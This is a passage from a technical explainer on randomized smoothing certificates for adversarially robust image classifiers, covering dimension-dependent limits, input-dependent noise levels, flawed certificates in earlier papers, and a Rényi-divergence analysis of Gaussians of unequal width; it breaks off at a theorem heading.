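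A limit of 5σ has almost no effect in practice. The formula gives no limit once p_A reaches 1 − 5·10⁻⁷, where the exact radius is only 4.89σ. With 100,000 votes, one can certify at most about 3.8σ.

Xia and colleagues' plot of the decline sets σ = 1/√N. This keeps the total length of the noise at about 1, so the noise on each pixel gets weaker as the image grows, and the radius shrinks with it. Cohen and colleagues' results show that larger images can tolerate a greater total length of noise, so holding it fixed is not the right comparison. At σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet picture is seven times as long as on a CIFAR-10 picture, and their smoothed classifier still got 57% of the ImageNet pictures right.

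The bound implies that, to certify a perturbation of a given ℓ2 size, the noise vector must be at least about √N/5 times as long as the perturbation. This factor is 11 for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Gaussian noise meets this requirement with the same σ at every N.

### Certificates that use more information

All these limits apply to certificates that use only the class probabilities under one noise distribution. Ettedgui and colleagues argue that this lack of information causes the limits, not smoothing itself, since the real classifier may be much more robust than the worst one with the same probabilities.

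They illustrate this with noise spread evenly over a ball and a second class that occupies a cone. The narrower the cone, the more the certificate underestimates the true robustness. If the cone vanishes, the classifier gives the same answer everywhere and no attack can succeed, yet the certified probability of that answer after an attack tends to 0 as N grows. Because the noise never reaches outside the ball, the certificate must hold even if everything out there belongs to the other class. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a small shift moves much of it outside the original ball.

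This example again depends on what one holds fixed. Uniform noise from a ball of radius r has a standard deviation of r/√(N + 2) in each coordinate, which shrinks toward zero as N grows if r stays constant. The example also depends on the ball's hard edge, because with Gaussian noise the same classifier has p_A = 1 and an unlimited certified radius.

Their evidence from real networks does not depend on N growing. They took CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise and slightly widened the noise used to probe them. If the standard certificate were exact at an image, widening the noise should lower the top class's share of votes. The share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so a certificate that uses more information could improve on the standard one for those images.

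Ettedgui and colleagues propose testing the base classifier under several noise distributions and finding the worst classifier consistent with all the results. The smoothed classifier still uses only its original noise, so its accuracy doesn't change. They prove that with enough distributions, the certificate can get as close as desired to the true worst case. But the number their proof requires grows exponentially with the input dimension N, which is infeasible for 3,072 coordinates unless one already knows something about the shape of the decision boundary.

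Double sampling randomized smoothing, which Linyi Li and three co-authors introduced in 2022, needs only two distributions. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) describes the method as smoothing with a generalised Gaussian and also measuring the class probability under a truncated version of the noise. It reports that the method can certify an ℓ2 radius of order √N but requires extra computation. After division by √N, the ℓ∞ radius would then no longer shrink with the dimension. A radius of order √N cannot hold for every classifier. With Gaussian noise, a half-space classifier changes its answer at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so no additional information can justify certifying a larger radius. The gain is possible only when the second measurement rules such classifiers out.

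### Splitting the image

Xia and colleagues' own remedy, dual randomized smoothing, divides the image in two. In each 2 × 2 block, one half-image takes the two pixels on one diagonal and the other takes the remaining two. A separate base classifier votes on noisy copies of each half, and the method adds the two sets of vote shares. If the leading class has shares p_l and p_r in the two halves, and all other votes count as going to a single rival, the certified radius is

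(σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_l) + Φ⁻¹(p_r)).

To change the answer, an attacker has to move the two halves by distances that add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) + Φ⁻¹(p_r)). The smallest such perturbation in ℓ2 norm moves both halves equally far, so the certified radius is this sum divided by √2. If p_l and p_r both equal the p_A of an ordinary smoothed classifier, the radius is √2 times that classifier's radius.

But each classifier sees only half the pixels, which tends to lower its share. For a linear classifier that relies equally on both halves, this loss cancels the gain from splitting. If the image is at distance D from the full classifier's boundary, it is only D/√2 from the boundary of each half's classifier, and the formula again gives exactly D. Splitting helps only if real networks lose less from the missing pixels than a linear classifier does.

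In Xia and colleagues' experiments with ordinary noise training, splitting the input in half raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 42.4% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet. The split classifiers used noise levels of 0.18 and 0.36 instead of 0.25 and 0.50, since the factor of √2 lets them reach the same radius with less noise. Certification takes twice as many network runs, because each half needs its own 100,000 samples.

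The split classifier's advantage at large radii is smaller than it looks. At radius 2.0 on ImageNet, Xia and colleagues report certified accuracy of 21.0% for the split classifier and 0% for ordinary smoothing. But they tried ordinary smoothing only up to σ = 0.50, which is too little noise to certify that radius with 100,000 votes. Cohen and colleagues had already reached 19% at that radius using ordinary smoothing with σ = 1.00.

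Splitting also doesn't change how the limit depends on dimension. Xia and colleagues state that their limit falls as 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n here are the dimensions of the two halves. For equal halves this is 2√2/√N, which falls at the same rate as 1/√N. With σ fixed, neither the split nor the unsplit limit falls toward zero, and splitting raises the limit from about 5σ to about 7σ at any image size.

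## Extending the certificate to noise that varies between inputs

An ordinary smoothed classifier uses the same noise level for every image, although some images tolerate far more noise than others. In 2020 and 2021 several groups used input-dependent smoothing, in which the noise level σ(x) varies with the input. Their first certificates were wrong because they reused the formula for constant noise. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) explained the error and extended the 2018 Rényi certificate to unequal noise levels. The new formula depends on the input dimension N, which had cancelled out of the 2018 formula.

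### Why one noise level does not suit every input

With 100,000 votes, sampling limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.46 at σ = 0.12. An image ten times that far from the decision boundary still gets a radius of 0.46. Plots of certified accuracy therefore fall abruptly to zero at this limit, a drop that Súkeník and colleagues call a "waterfall".

Raising σ increases the largest radius that can be certified but lowers accuracy. Súkeník and colleagues ran Cohen and colleagues' procedure at several noise levels and found that accuracy fell from 81% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at σ = 1.00. Most of the loss came from abstentions, which rose from 4% to 29%, while wrong answers rose from 15% to 24%. The procedure sets p_B to 1 − p_A, so it abstains whenever it cannot show that the leading class has more than half the votes. Estimating p_B separately or drawing more votes would recover some of these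 images, so the noise itself caused only part of the loss.

Heavy noise also hurts some classes more than others. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 1 has a typical length of √3,072 ≈ 55. If the base classifier predicts "cat" only inside a region that fits into a ball of much smaller radius, almost every noisy copy lands outside the region, and the smoothed classifier never predicts "cat", even at the region's centre. Mohapatra and co-authors proved in 2020 that a class confined to a ball of radius R disappears by the time σ reaches R√(K/N), where K is the number of classes and N is the number of input dimensions. For ten classes and a ball of radius 10 in the space of CIFAR-10 images, this limit is σ = 0.57. Regions that open outward expand into the space that the bounded regions lose.

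Súkeník and colleagues quote the accuracies that Mohapatra and co-authors measured on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.12, accuracy was 67% on the worst class, cat, and 92% on the best. At σ = 1, it was 22% on cat and 68% on ship. The networks had been trained on noisy images, so such training only partly prevents the effect.

The ceiling is a reason to raise σ, and the other two problems are reasons to lower it. The best compromise differs between images. In *Insta-RS*, Chen, Kong and colleagues (2021) plotted the certified radius of three CIFAR-10 images against the noise level. One radius was still growing at σ = 1.00, and another peaked near 0.85. The third image was classified correctly only below about 0.6 and had its largest radius at 0.25, the lowest level tested. A rule that gives less noise to images near the decision boundary and more to those far from it could in principle ease all three problems.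 Súkeník and colleagues tested such a rule on points in a plane, where one class fills a narrow wedge. It classified more points correctly and certified larger radii than a constant-noise classifier with the same average σ.

### Certificates that reused the constant-noise formula

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, chose σ separately for each test image by maximising the exact radius of 2019. They started from a fixed noise level and adjusted it in small steps that increased the estimated radius. They then estimated p_A and p_B with 100,000 votes at the chosen level and put them into the same formula. Chen and colleagues instead searched 16 noise levels from 0.25 to 1.00. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, gave each coordinate its own noise level. This makes the certified region an ellipsoid, which can extend further in directions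 where the classifier is more stable.

The usual guarantee does not hold when each input has its own noise level, although Chen and colleagues write that it "remains valid". Let x0 be the certified input, with noise level σ0, and x1 a perturbed version of it. The formula guarantees that the same class wins at both points if both get noise of level σ0. But when someone submits x1, the search for a noise level runs again and may choose a different level, σ1. The proof does not cover the votes at x1 under σ1. Likewise, Eiras and colleagues' formula for ellipsoids is correct if every input gets the same set of noise levels, but not if the levels are tuned for each input.

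Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in the plane. The base classifier answers 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), class 0 wins by a wide margin even under heavy noise, so the formula's radius keeps growing with σ. At σ = 20, class 1 gets about 0.005% of the votes and the formula gives a radius of 77, so the certified region includes the origin. But at the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 stays near that value, because class 1 would lose its lead under much heavier noise. The classifier therefore answers 1 at a point where the certificate guaranteed 0. If σ were also 20 at the origin, the classifier would answer 0 there and the certificate would be correct.

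The example is extreme. With Alfarra and colleagues' step size, the search would need nearly 100,000 steps to climb from 0.25 to 20, while their timings for CIFAR-10 are for 900 steps. But a certificate has to hold in extreme cases too, and in high dimensions a much smaller difference can make certification impossible. For a CIFAR-10 image, a gap of a few per cent between σ0 and σ1 can be enough. The closest two levels on Chen and colleagues' list are 3% apart, and neither search ensures that neighbouring inputs get similar levels.

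The search can also lower accuracy, though this does not affect the proof. It maximizes the radius without using the correct label, so it may choose a noise level at which a wrong class leads by a wide margin. When Chen and colleagues applied their search to a CIFAR-10 network trained by Cohen and colleagues' method, the reported average radius rose from 0.555 to 0.634, but accuracy fell from 66.8% to 57.6%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 44% to 32%. Two other CIFAR-10 networks became about one percentage point more accurate, and training with noise levels set for each input raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 70.1%.

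### Remembering earlier answers

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged the problem in a later version of their paper and added a memory. The classifier stores every input it has certified, with its class and certified ball, and checks each new input against them. Suppose it has certified one picture as "cat" with radius 1. If a new picture at distance 0.8 would be classified as "dog", the classifier returns "cat" instead and limits the new radius to 0.2, so that the new ball fits inside the old one. If the new picture is at distance 1.3 and has a radius of 0.5, the classifier still returns "dog" but reduces the radius to 0.3 so that the balls do not overlap.

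This does make the certificates true for one classifier with one memory, since every later input inside a stored ball gets the stored answer. But the proof no longer uses the constant-noise formula, and the memory would enforce a radius of any size, however it was computed. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could have a radius of 4 or 5 without their balls overlapping, using a classifier with hardly any noise. Its certified accuracy would look far better than that of any real method.

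Alfarra and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that exaggerated radii would force wrong answers on later inputs and so lower certified accuracy. That would be true if later inputs often landed in earlier balls. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, however, they never found overlapping balls with different classes, so certified accuracy never fell for this reason. They attribute this partly to the large distances between images compared with the certified radii. The lack of overlaps is not evidence that the original radii were sound, because a certificate concerns perturbed copies of an image, and other test images are much further away.

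The memory also makes the answers depend on the order of the inputs, as Alfarra and colleagues concede. If an altered picture arrives before the original, the classifier stores its answer for the altered one and may then return that answer for the original. Two devices with the same network but different memories can give different answers inside a certified ball unless they share every stored input. The storage grows with each input, and each new input must be compared with all the stored ones. The added time was modest in tests, where certifying an image, including the search for σ, took 1.8 seconds instead of 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and 136 instead of 109.5 on ImageNet.

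Eiras and colleagues adopted the memory and extended it to ellipsoids, and they mention that this approach is resource-intensive. Chen and colleagues withdrew their paper in September 2021. In their note, they announce a complete rewrite, including the proofs, but do not say that the guarantee was wrong.

### The divergence between Gaussians of unequal width

A certificate that needs no memory has to compare the votes at x0 under σ0 with the votes at x1 under σ1. Súkeník and colleagues do this by generalising the exact method of Cohen and colleagues in the main part of their paper, and the Rényi method of Li and colleagues in an appendix. The Rényi version follows the 2018 proof but uses a new formula for the divergence between the noisy images.

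Take one coordinate. Its noisy value has a bell-curve density centred at b with noise level σ0 for the certified input, and one centred at a with noise level σ1 for the perturbed input. The Rényi divergence of the second from the first contains the integral of the second density to the power α times the first to the power 1 − α. Multiplying them adds the exponents, and z² then has the coefficient

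−½ · (α/σ1² + (1 − α)/σ0²) = −σ_α² / (2σ0²σ1²),

where

σ_α² = (1 − α)σ1² + ασ0².

If σ_α² is positive, the product is again a bell curve in z, multiplied by a constant. Completing the square gives that constant as exp[α(α − 1)(a − b)²/(2σ_α²)]. Integrating the bell curve, together with the factors in front of the two densities, gives σ0^α · σ1^(1−α)/σ_α. With equal noise levels this last expression is 1. Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives the divergence for one coordinate:

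α(a − b)²/(2σ_α²) + V_α, with V_α = 1/(α − 1) · ln(σ0^α · σ1^(1−α)/σ_α).

Adding over all N coordinates turns the squared shifts into L², as in 2018, but V_α now appears once for each coordinate:

D_α = αL²/(2σ_α²) + N · V_α.

Only the L² term depends on how far the attacker has moved the input, so the divergence is N · V_α even when x1 equals x0. V_α is the divergence between two bell curves with the same centre and widths σ0 and σ1, so it is positive whenever the widths differ. It depends only on their ratio and on α.

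For σ0 = 1, σ1 = 0.8 and α = 2, σ_α² is 2 − 0.64 = 1.36 and V_α is 0.069. Ten coordinates therefore contribute 0.69, not counting the shift in the input itself.

### Which orders are allowed

The integral is finite only if σ_α² is positive. If σ0 is larger than σ1, this holds for every α above 1, because σ_α² equals σ0² + (α − 1)(σ0² − σ1²). If σ0 is smaller than σ1, α must stay below

σ1²/(σ1² − σ0²).

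The noise at x1 is then wider than the noise at x0, so the ratio of the two densities grows without bound far from the centre. A high order gives these large ratios so much weight that the integral becomes infinite. The order must stay below about 3.3 for σ1 = 1.2σ0, and below 4/3 for σ1 = 2σ0.

Súkeník and colleagues also allow orders between 0 and 1, which Li and colleagues did not use. The proof still works because, although the curve z^α bends downward instead of upward, the factor 1/(α − 1) also changes sign, so the same tied vote gives the smallest divergence. These orders can be useful when σ1 is much larger than σ0 and few orders above 1 remain usable. The case α = 1 is handled by taking the limit.

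### Theorem B.5

The rest of the proof is the same as in 2018. The winner at x1 is the same as at x0 if the divergence between the noisy images is below the class-change threshold T_α:

αL²/(2σ_α²) + N · V_α < T_α.

Solving for L at the best allowed order gives the certified radius R:

R² = sup (2σ_α²/α) · (T_α − N · V_α),

where sup now covers only the allowed orders. This is Theorem B.5 of Súkeník and colleagues, written with V_α and T_α in place of the full expressions. If N · V_α is at least T_α at every allowed order, the theorem certifies nothing, however small the perturbation.

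The printed version contains several misprints. In the lemma, the theorem and the proof, 2σ_α² appears as 2σ1² + 2α(σ0² − σ1), where the last σ1 should be squared. Near the end of the proof, a reversed inequality requires the squared distance between x0 and x1 to be at least the bound, when it should be at most the bound. As printed, it would certify large perturbations and not small ones. The range of orders for σ0 < σ1 also wrongly includes its upper endpoint, where σ_α is 0 and the divergence is infinite. The result holds once these errors are corrected.

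We can check the formula by setting σ0 = σ1 = σ. Then σ_α equals σ at every order and V_α is 0, so the formula becomes R² = σ² · sup (2/α) · T_α. For orders above 1, this is Theorem 2 of Li and colleagues. N drops out because it only multiplies V_α.

For an example with unequal noise levels, let p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01, σ0 = 1, σ1 = 0.8 and N = 10. At order 2 the threshold is 3.23, and subtracting 0.69 for the difference in noise levels leaves 2.53. R² is then 1.36 × 2.53 = 3.45, so R is about 1.86. Other orders improve R by less than 0.01. The constant-noise radius at σ = 1 is 1.91, so in ten dimensions the difference in noise levels reduces the radius only slightly. With the same two levels in 48 or more dimensions, the method certifies no radius.

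The theorem also gives a sensible result in the circle example. At (50, 0), with σ0 = 20 there and σ1 = 0.25 elsewhere, it certifies a radius of about 22 instead of 77. The smaller radius excludes the origin, which is 50 away and where the prediction does change.

### From one other noise level to a function σ(x)

Theorem B.5 assumes that x0 gets noise level σ0 and every other point gets σ1. No useful rule for choosing σ works this way, since σ would jump as soon as the input moved away from x0. Súkeník and colleagues say that extending the theorem to general functions σ(x) would require further work. They include it to show how N enters the Rényi method, and base their practical certificate on the exact method.

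The proof compares only two points, so the noise at any third point is irrelevant. For a given rule σ(x), one can therefore apply the theorem to each perturbed input x1 separately, using σ1 = σ(x1). A radius L is valid at x0 if every x1 within distance L of x0 is closer to x0 than the radius R for its own noise level. Because there are infinitely many such points to check, a usable certificate also needs a proven limit on how much σ(x) can change over a given distance, which the searches of 2020 and 2021 did not have.

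## Why the conditions become extreme at the size of a CIFAR-10 image

When the noise levels at x0 and x1 differ, Theorem B.5 subtracts N · V_α from the class-change threshold before it allows the attacker any distance at all. Only what is left of the threshold can cover a change to the input. The certified radius is therefore positive only if some allowed order α satisfies

N · V_α < T_α.

The right side depends only on p_A, p_B and α, while for a fixed ratio σ1/σ0 the left side grows in proportion to N. Unless σ0 and σ1 are equal, the left side exceeds the right once N is large enough, and no perturbation can be certified.

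The printed theorem contains misprints, so its N term is worth checking against an independent source. *The Relative Gaussian Mechanism and its Application to Private Gradient Descent* (2023) derives the divergence between two Gaussians of unequal width for a different purpose. Its formula agrees with the corrected one, including the N term, which is proportional to the dimension.

### A difference of 20%

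Súkeník and colleagues plot the certified radius against the dimension for p_A = 0.99, σ0 = 1 and σ1 = 0.8. With p_B = 0.01, the corrected formula gives these values:

| Dimension N | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 1.86 |
| 20 | 1.60 |
| 30 | 1.27 |
| 40 | 0.84 |
| 47 | 0.23 |
| 48 or more | none |

The first value is correct, even though it is larger than the radius of 1.91 for equal noise. When σ1 is below σ0, σ_α is larger than σ0, so a given shift of the input produces less divergence. In one dimension, this reduction is larger than the divergence added by the unequal noise, but with nine or more coordinates it is smaller.

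A colour picture of 4 × 4 pixels already has 48 coordinates. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072, and the condition fails there. At every order above 1, the difference in noise alone produces a divergence of more than 132, while the threshold for these probabilities cannot exceed 3.91. Orders below 1 shrink both the divergence and the threshold, but the condition still fails.

In the opposite case, where the certified input has the lower level, σ0 = 0.8, and the perturbed input has σ1 = 1, the radius disappears beyond 28 coordinates instead of 47. This happens because the density ratios are large far from the centre. These large ratios also restrict the allowed orders in this case.

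A more confident classifier raises the threshold only a little, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of 1/(1 − p_A). At a ratio of 0.8, each tenfold reduction in 1 − p_A adds roughly 40 to 50 coordinates. Cohen and colleagues usually draw 100,000 votes, which is enough to prove a p_A of at most 0.99993. That p_A allows 131 coordinates, fewer than the 147 in a 7 × 7 colour picture. To reach the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, 1 − p_A would have to be about 10⁻⁶⁵.

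Estimating the runner-up's probability separately does not make the certificate work for an image this size either. Suppose p_A is 0.99 and the remaining votes are spread over so many classes that p_B is close to zero. The threshold then rises to 4.6 at every order above 1, and the limit rises from 47 to 106 coordinates.

### Telling two noise levels apart

The conditions depend on N because the noise level is easier to estimate from more values. Suppose someone receives a noisy copy of a known picture and has to guess whether the noise level σ was 0.5 or 0.4. Subtracting the picture leaves N independent noise values, whose spread gives an estimate of σ with a typical relative error of about 1/√(2N). This error is 22% with ten values, which makes the two levels hard to tell apart, but 1.3% with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, which makes a 20% difference obvious.

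The length of a CIFAR-10 noise vector also distinguishes σ = 0.5 from σ = 0.4. At σ = 0.5 the length is about 27.7 and rarely differs from this by more than 1. At σ = 0.4 it is about 22.2. Someone who guesses 0.5 whenever the length is above 24.6, and 0.4 otherwise, will be wrong less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

Súkeník and colleagues explain the growth of the divergence by treating the noisy image as a sample of N measurements and the equality of σ0 and σ1 as a hypothesis to test. If the hypothesis is false, a test rejects it with more confidence as N grows, even when the two inputs are identical.

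This matters for robustness because the certificate assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it has to allow for one that performs exactly this test and returns class A when the noise looks like 0.5 and class B when it looks like 0.4. A real network is very unlikely to behave like that, but p_A and p_B alone do not rule it out.

Because the attacker has a fixed ℓ2 budget, spreading a shift of the input over more coordinates makes it smaller in each one, and the total evidence for it stays at L²/σ². A difference in noise level, however, has its full effect in every coordinate, so each additional coordinate adds as much evidence as the first.

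van Erven and Harremoës describe what happens with infinitely many coordinates. Two Gaussians with equal noise and a shift of finite total length never become perfectly distinguishable. By a theorem of Kakutani, two distributions with independent coordinates do become perfectly distinguishable if their divergences add up to infinity. With σ1/σ0 fixed at any value other than 1, every coordinate contributes the same positive amount, so the sum is infinite however close the ratio is to 1.

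### Nearly equal noise levels

No useful rule for σ(x) needs to change the noise by 20% within a certified ball, so small differences are more relevant in practice. Let s = ln(σ1/σ0), which for small differences is close to the relative difference. The cost per coordinate is then

V_α = −s − ln[1 − (α − 1)(e^(2s) − 1)] / (2(α − 1)).

For small s, e^(2s) − 1 is about 2s + 2s², and ln(1 − y) is about −y − y²/2. Substituting both and keeping terms up to s² turns the second part of the formula into s + αs². The s cancels, which leaves

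V_α ≈ αs², and therefore N · V_α ≈ αN(ln(σ1/σ0))².

The divergence is quadratic in the difference in noise levels, so halving the difference reduces it to a quarter. Van Erven and Harremoës give a general rule of this form: when a parameter of a distribution changes slightly, the Rényi divergence is about α/2 times the squared change times the Fisher information, which measures how much an observation tells us about the parameter. For ln σ, the Fisher information of one Gaussian coordinate is 2, so the rule gives αs² again. They say they know of no reference with the exact technical conditions for the rule, but here the result follows directly from the Gaussian formula.

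The divergence from the shift also simplifies, because σ_α is close to σ0. Adding the two parts gives

D_α ≈ α · [L²/(2σ0²) + Ns²].

Both parts are now proportional to α. Dividing by α and choosing the best order therefore works exactly as with equal noise. If R_eq is the Rényi radius for equal noise of level σ0, the certificate holds as long as

L² + 2Nσ0²s² < R_eq².

This has the form of Pythagoras' theorem. A difference in noise level reduces the radius as much as an extra perturbation of size √(2N) · σ0|s|, at right angles to the actual one, would. For CIFAR-10, √(2N) is about 78.4, so a change in σ of only 0.01 has the same effect as a perturbation of about 0.78.

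Setting L to zero gives the largest difference at which any radius remains:

|ln(σ1/σ0)| < (R_eq/σ0)/√(2N).

The factor 1/√(2N) is also the typical relative error in estimating σ from N noise values. For p_A = 0.99, R_eq/σ0 is 1.91, so the two noise levels may differ by at most 1.91 times that error. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the maximum difference is 2.4%.

The approximation becomes less accurate as the difference between σ0 and σ1 grows. It overstates the Rényi divergence when σ1 is below σ0 and understates it when σ1 is above. For example, at σ1/σ0 = 0.8 and order 2, it gives a divergence of 0.100 per coordinate, while the exact value is 0.069.

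### The limits for CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ0 = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the Rényi radius is 0.95 when the noise levels are equal. If the perturbed input gets σ1 = 0.49, the full formula gives a radius of 0.55 and the approximation gives 0.53. At σ1 = 0.51, the radius is 0.54. The permitted levels run from about 0.488 to 0.512, so σ1 = 0.48 gives no certified radius.

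The next table shows how confident the classifier must be for a CIFAR-10 image to have any positive radius when σ1 is lower than σ0. The last column gives the number of unanimous votes needed to prove such a p_A at 99.9% confidence. Both columns assume that p_B = 1 − p_A.

| σ1 is lower by | Smallest p_A | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.84 | 39 |
| 2% | 0.973 | 250 |
| 3% | 0.998 | 3,000 |
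| 5% | 0.9999975 | 2.7 million |
| 10% | 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 20% | 1 − 10⁻⁶⁵ | 7 × 10⁶⁵ |

The requirement is hard to meet when the noise levels differ by 3% and impractical when they differ by 5%. The two closest noise levels that Chen and colleagues searched in 2021 are 3% apart, so even moving from one to the other would leave only the most confidently classified images with a certificate of this kind.

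The limits for other datasets follow from the same condition. This table gives the smallest ratio σ1/σ0 at which the Rényi certificate has a positive radius. For ImageNet, it assumes 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, as Súkeník and colleagues do.

| p_A | MNIST (N = 784) | CIFAR-10 (N = 3,072) | ImageNet (N = 196,608) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| 0.99 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.997 |
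| 0.999 | 0.935 | 0.967 | 0.996 |
| 0.99993 | 0.918 | 0.959 | 0.995 |

Even when all 100,000 votes agree, σ1 can be only about 4% below σ0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% below it on ImageNet. The limits on increases are slightly tighter. At p_A = 0.99, σ1 can exceed σ0 by at most 4.8% on MNIST, 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on ImageNet. The certified radius is zero at each of these limits, so σ0 and σ1 must be even closer to give a radius of useful size.

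Larger images tolerate more noise, but higher resolution does not relax the limits. In Cohen and colleagues' averaging construction, doubling the side length of an image doubles both σ and the certified radius, so R_eq/σ0 stays the same. But N quadruples, so √(2N) doubles and the permitted relative difference halves. Because the noise level doubles, the permitted absolute difference stays the same.

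### How fast σ(x) may change

For a rule σ(x), the important quantity is how much the noise level can change over a given distance. Suppose ln σ(x) changes by at most r per unit of ℓ2 distance. At distance L from x0, |s| is then at most rL. Putting this into the Pythagorean condition gives a radius of about

R_eq / √(1 + 2Nσ0²r²).

On CIFAR-10 with σ0 = 0.5, letting the noise level σ change by 1% per unit of distance reduces the radius by only 7%, but σ then needs a distance of 69 to double. The largest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images, from all black to all white, is √3,072 ≈ 55, so σ could not double even between those two, whereas the searches of 2020 and 2021 were meant to choose among noise levels that differ by a factor of four or more.

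At a rate of 10% per unit, σ could double over a distance of 7, but the certified radius would fall to a quarter of its equal-noise value. The loss depends on the product of σ0 and r, so a rule with less noise overall can vary the noise faster for the same loss. With σ0 = 0.12, the loss at a rate of 4% per unit is about the same 7%.

### Which method the verdict is about

Súkeník and colleagues conclude that the method is "not useful for big N". They write that the conditions on p_A, σ0 and σ1 are "so extreme, that barely any inputs would yield a positive certified radius".

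How fair that is depends on the difference between the noise levels. At the 20% difference in their plot, no realistic number of votes could certify any CIFAR-10 image. At 2%, an image needs p_A of about 0.973 to get a certificate. With σ = 0.5, this corresponds to a radius of 0.96 under the exact constant-noise formula. Cohen and colleagues certified 22% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0, so perhaps a fifth of the test images would get a positive radius. That is more than "barely any", but a large share of those radii would be very small.

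The verdict concerns the extension to unequal noise levels. It is easy to misread because, just before it, Súkeník and colleagues write that "the method of" Li and colleagues suffers from the curse of dimensionality, without saying they mean their own generalisation of it. They call it the generalised method in the next section of their appendix, and the conditions they list include two noise levels, while the 2018 certificate has only one. When σ1 equals σ0, the N term vanishes and the condition for a positive radius is just T_α > 0, which holds whenever p_A is greater than p_B.

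The experiments are consistent with this. Li and colleagues obtained non-trivial certificates on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger images of ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, enough for a 20% difference in noise to make the extended certificate useless.

This conclusion does not apply to every method that gives different inputs different noise, because the N term appears only if the noise level changes between the certified input and a perturbed input that the certificate must cover. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the exact constant-noise radius remains valid if σ(x) is constant within the certified ball, even if it varies outside. The 2018 radius also remains valid under this condition, because its proof compares x0 with only one perturbed input at a time. Two distant images can therefore have noise levels of 0.25 and 1.00 without a dimension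 penalty, as long as each level is constant throughout the ball around its image.

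## Whether a better proof could avoid the limit

A better proof could not avoid the limit, even though the Rényi bound is loose. With equal noise, the Rényi radius is about a fifth smaller than the exact one, which might have explained the failure on CIFAR-10. In the main part of their paper, Súkeník and colleagues extend the exact method of 2019 to unequal noise levels. With a perfect proof, σ1 can differ from σ0 by about a quarter more than with the Rényi proof, but the allowed difference still shrinks as 1/√N.

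### The worst classifier becomes a ball

The method again looks for the base classifier that gives class A the share p_A at x0 and the smallest possible share at x1. Everything that is not A counts as B, so p_B = 1 − p_A. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst classifier answers B on the noisy images z whose density rises by the largest factor between x0 and x1. The logarithm of that factor is

N ln(σ0/σ1) + ‖z − x0‖²/(2σ0²) − ‖z − x1‖²/(2σ1²).

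With equal noise levels the squares of z cancel, and the region is the half-space of 2019. With unequal levels they remain. If σ1 is below σ0, the last term wins far from the image, so the factor is large only inside a ball with its centre at

x0 + σ0²/(σ0² − σ1²) · (x1 − x0).

If σ1 is above σ0, B gets everything outside a ball, whose centre, by the same formula, is on the opposite side of x0 from x1. For σ0 = 0.5 and σ1 = 0.49, the centre is about 25 times as far from x0 as x1 is. As σ1 approaches σ0, the centre moves to infinity, and the ball's surface near the image approaches the flat boundary of a half-space.

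No closed formula gives the probability that Gaussian noise lands in such a ball, but software can compute it. Measured in units of the noise level, the squared distance from a noisy image to a fixed point follows a non-central chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. Let F_N(λ, t) be the probability that such a variable is below t, where λ is the squared distance between the fixed point and the centre of the noise, in the same units. For a ball of radius R, an attack of length L and σ1 below σ0, class B has these shares:

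at x0: F_N( σ0²L²/(σ0² − σ1²)², R²/σ0² )

at x1: F_N( σ1²L²/(σ0² − σ1²)², R²/σ1² ).

The share at x0 must equal 1 − p_A, which fixes R. The second line then gives the largest share B can have at x1, which Súkeník and colleagues call ξ(L). If ξ(L) is below one half, A wins at x1 whatever the network is. When σ1 is above σ0, B's region is the outside of the ball, so its shares are 1 minus these values. The printed formula for R in that case has the wrong coefficient for L², but this does not affect the certificate, which obtains R from p_A.

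Súkeník and colleagues prove that ξ(L) never falls as L grows. If ξ(0) is above one half, no point with noise level σ1 can be certified from x0, however close it is.

### Two balls around the same image

Suppose x1 equals x0 and σ1 is slightly below σ0. The worst region for B is then a ball centred on the clean image. Noise of level σ1 lands in a ball of radius R exactly as often as noise of level σ0 lands in a ball of radius R · σ0/σ1. Weakening the noise from σ0 to σ1 therefore changes the probability of landing in the ball by the same amount as keeping the noise at σ0 and slightly enlarging the ball.

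If the smaller ball holds 1% of the noise and σ1 is 4% below σ0, the larger ball holds 1.1% in two dimensions and 80% in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

The contrast arises because a ball's volume grows as the N-th power of its radius, so in 3,072 dimensions the larger ball has about 10⁵⁴ times the volume of the smaller one. The density of the noise falls with distance from the centre, and the two effects balance at about σ√N, so the noise gathers in a shell at that distance. The shell's radius grows with N, but its thickness, measured by the standard deviation of the noise length, stays at about σ/√2. Súkeník and colleagues make the same point with the squared length, which has mean Nσ² and standard deviation σ²√(2N).

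For σ0 = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the shell is at a distance of 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The ball that holds 1% of the noise has a radius of 26.9, just inside the shell. Lowering the noise level to 0.49 moves the shell inward and puts 22% of the noise in the same ball. At 0.48 the share is 80%, and at 0.47 it is 99%.

### Theorem 2.4

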